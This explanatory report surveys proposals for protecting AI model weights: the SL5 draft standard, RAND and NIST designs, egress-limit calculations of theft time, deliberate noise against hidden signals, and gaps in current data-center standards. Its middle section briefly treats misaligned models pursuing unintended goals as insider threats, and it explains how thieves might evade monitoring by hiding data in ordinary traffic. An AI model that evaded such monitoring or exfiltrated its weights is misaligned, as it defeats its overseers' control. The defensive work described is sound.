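*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published for the task force in March, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft relies on isolation rather than luck to stop such an attacker. The company's most sensitive network has no outside connections, and the weights stay in isolated "weight enclaves" within it, each inside a single building.

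The emissions rules come from government buildings that handle secret intelligence. The rooms are fully enclosed, normally windowless, and shielded to keep radio signals in. The racks in the weight enclaves have their own additional shielding. Power conditioning is supposed to stop anyone learning secrets from the power line, which is a more ambitious goal than smoothing the power draw enough to satisfy a utility.

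Thiergart and colleagues call for a hardware limit on how fast data can leave each enclave, meant to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". They also call for monitoring of unusual traffic and hidden messages, but a thief who evades it by hiding in ordinary traffic still can't send data faster than the hardware allows. Noise that affects the monitoring therefore matters much less than it would in a facility that relies on detection.

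Only approved and signed code may run in an enclave. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. Two people with the company's highest clearance must always be present in the secure rooms, and they escort everyone else. The draft treats misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as a distinct form of insider threat. Many defenses against states should also work against these models, but the draft contains none designed specifically for them.

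The draft is version 0.1, and it leaves some of the most important numbers blank. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how much attenuation the racks need or how fast data may leave an enclave, so an inspector could not fully test a building against the draft today. They also question whether certification by a company's own security officer would mean much compared with government accreditation.

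The limit would also make it hard to train one model across several sites. Any transfer above it would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues speculate about couriers carrying training updates between buildings once a day. They mainly have in mind a company that uses its models mostly for internal research and so has much less to send out than a public chatbot service.

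### Designs for serving users

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an SL5 facility for running finished models. It would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Its designers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. Two years earlier, RAND had judged SL5 out of reach, but it now considers such a facility buildable with proven technology.

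Much of the difference comes from limiting the facility's connectivity, preventing its operators from freely changing its software, and restricting physical access, which also gives insiders fewer opportunities. Because of these limits, RAND recommends the facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. RAND's summary of the proposal does not mention emissions or ambient noise.

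NIST's draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers a broader range of facilities. It leaves buildings and physical infrastructure to a separate project, so it sets no rule on emissions. It mentions egress limits but does not require them. It accepts shared hardware as normal but warns about side channels and about sensitive data that one customer's job may leave in a chip's memory for the next customer to find.

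Guo and Tomlinson recommend more logging and monitoring, human approval for critical actions, and confidential computing, which uses a protected part of the hardware to keep data even from the operator. They do not treat ambient noise as a protection, and they mention "noisy-neighbor" activity only as a threat. The draft is nonbinding groundwork for later guidelines, and a search found no revised version since comments closed.

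### How long a theft takes

A limit on egress uses the size of the weights against the thief. The time needed is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave:

time = size in bits / bits per second.

The table applies this to a 256-bit encryption key, MIRI's 70-gigabyte model and a one-terabyte model, the size RAND gives for some frontier models.

| Limit on egress | 256-bit key | 70-gigabyte model | 1-terabyte model |
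|---|---|---|---|
| 889 bits per second (an SL3 example from RAND) | 0.3 seconds | 20 years | 285 years |
| 5,000 bits per second (MIRI's example) | 0.05 seconds | 3.5 years | 51 years |
| 12,700 bits per second (5% of a terabyte per year) | 0.02 seconds | 1.4 years | 20 years |
| 1 billion bits per second (an ordinary fast connection) | Under a millionth of a second | 9 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The first row comes from RAND's example of a server that sends researchers at most 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND describes this as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 100 bytes per second, eight times as much.

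A thief may not need all of a model's weights. RAND points out that copies with only 4 bits per weight still work fairly well, and that a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than their actual size. On that assumption, a thief could extract MIRI's model in about four months at 5,000 bits per second.

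Individual allowances also add up. RAND suggests that 50 approved researchers might each be allowed to extract a gigabyte a month. An intruder who took over all 50 accounts could remove 100 gigabytes in two months, or a terabyte in 20. The SL4 measure instead limits the total across all connections, which RAND suggests could be done with something as simple as low-capacity cables.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold its model weights. It called these controls preliminary and expected to tighten them until it would be very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to learn how data normally leaves its systems, which it said helped it detect problems. Setting an egress limit can therefore give an operator part of the baseline it needs for monitoring.

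A public service would struggle to stay within a very low limit on outgoing data because it has to send answers. Under RAND's example limit of 5% of a model's size a year, a service running a one-terabyte model could send out 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 34 million tokens a day. The service that Rinberg and colleagues imagined, which sends a terabyte a day, would use up that year's allowance in 72 minutes. It would need a much looser limit, perhaps combined with their method of replaying answers on a trusted server. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that an operator could also send less data by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

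RAND's experts disagreed sharply about egress limits. Some called them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Part of the reason may be that a training cluster that seldom has to send anything out could operate under a limit that would shut down a chatbot.

No practical limit on outgoing data protects small secrets. A ten-page description of a new training method might contain 30,000 characters, which could be sent out in 48 seconds at MIRI's rate. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize terabytes, whereas an employee can remember an algorithm. A later RAND report finds that such research ideas are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and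 people's expertise.

Keys need a different defense. Thiergart and colleagues propose storing them in a separate secure part of each AI chip that the rest of the server cannot read. If a key leaks anyway, the egress limit still protects the encrypted weights.

### Noise that the defender controls

MIRI argues that a defender who generates noise deliberately can still monitor for hidden signals, either by pausing the noise too briefly for a hidden sender to use the gap or by leaving the noise on and subtracting it from the sensors' readings.

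MIRI cites a demonstration in which ordinary radios suppressed their own noise by 39 decibels, leaving about one part in 8,000. Suppose the deliberate noise is 8,000 times as strong as a hidden signal. The thief's accomplice has to pick the signal out of that noise, while the defender's monitor can subtract most of it, leaving noise about as strong as the signal, plus any background noise already in the room.

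Under the square root law, the amount of hidden data depends on the monitor's noise relative to the accomplice's. If the two noise levels were equal before subtraction, subtracting the monitor's noise would cut the hidden data by a factor of up to 8,000. Ambient noise doesn't give the defender this advantage because nobody has a copy of it to subtract. The random jammer that Sobers and colleagues studied helped the hidden sender for the same reason.

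MIRI calculates, using the Shannon–Hartley formula, that limiting a 1 GHz-wide channel to 1,000 bits per second requires deliberate noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Shielding weakens the signal, so less noise is needed, and keeps the noise from disturbing equipment outside.

This argument is so far theoretical and comes from three weeks of desk research. The author expects governments to want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on it. The estimate that the equipment would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster it monitors is also provisional, particularly because the price of suitable power filters is hard to predict.

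The plan also accepts leaks of a few thousand bits per second, which is enough to leak a key. MIRI's scenario differs from ordinary theft in how much detection matters. An owner who wants to appear to comply with an international agreement loses if caught even once, while a foreign intelligence service that has already copied a model may not care much if the victim finds out. However, a company protecting its own weights controls the building, so it has less reason than MIRI's inspectors to worry that the owner will tamper with the equipment.

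### What existing data centers lack

These proposals describe what a well-protected facility would have. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of a training center that has one owner and one tenant. It found that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions unless the site handles classified information. Ordinary commercial sites may therefore depend on whatever metal and clutter they happen to have, even though none of the proposals includes clutter among its protections.

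The IAPS study, which draws on 21 experts, similarly lists side channels among the neglected threats and describes today's AI hardware as "likely poorly defended" against them. Because chip designs are secret, independent researchers have trouble studying the problem. The secrecy may also slow thieves, but it makes it harder for buyers to learn how much a chip leaks.

Monitoring can be hard even with a single tenant. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that methods that work on an ordinary company network may be infeasible at the speeds AI requires. Most of the traffic in a training cluster stays inside it, and the links between accelerators have no points where a monitor could inspect the data. Stopping a suspicious job also wastes expensive computing time, so staff have a reason to hesitate. Guo and Tomlinson's warnings about scale and AI agents as insiders also apply to single-tenant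 sites.

An egress limit avoids part of this problem, because the hardware at the boundary doesn't have to interpret the traffic inside. But it doesn't stop a person from walking out with a storage drive. The Foundation for American Innovation points to checkpoints as a particular weakness. A training run saves these copies of the model so that it can recover from a fault, but each copy is portable, and existing standards do not adequately cover the systems that store them. A company that moves large files on physical media, as the SL5 draft requires, has to guard the drives as carefully as the network.

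The Foundation for American Innovation calls the concentration of value in these facilities unprecedented and expects the threat to grow as the models improve. IAPS says companies are likely to spend too little on protection because they do not bear the full cost of a theft that harms national security or other firms. It also notes that foreign states often break into even high-security government systems, so an operator can meet a demanding standard and still have its weights stolen.

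Timing makes these gaps harder to close. IAPS observes that security is simpler and cheaper to include at the start than after a data center is finished. Thiergart and colleagues began with buildings, hardware and staff vetting for this reason. A company can slow its outgoing connections fairly quickly, but designing and building a shielded hall may take years.
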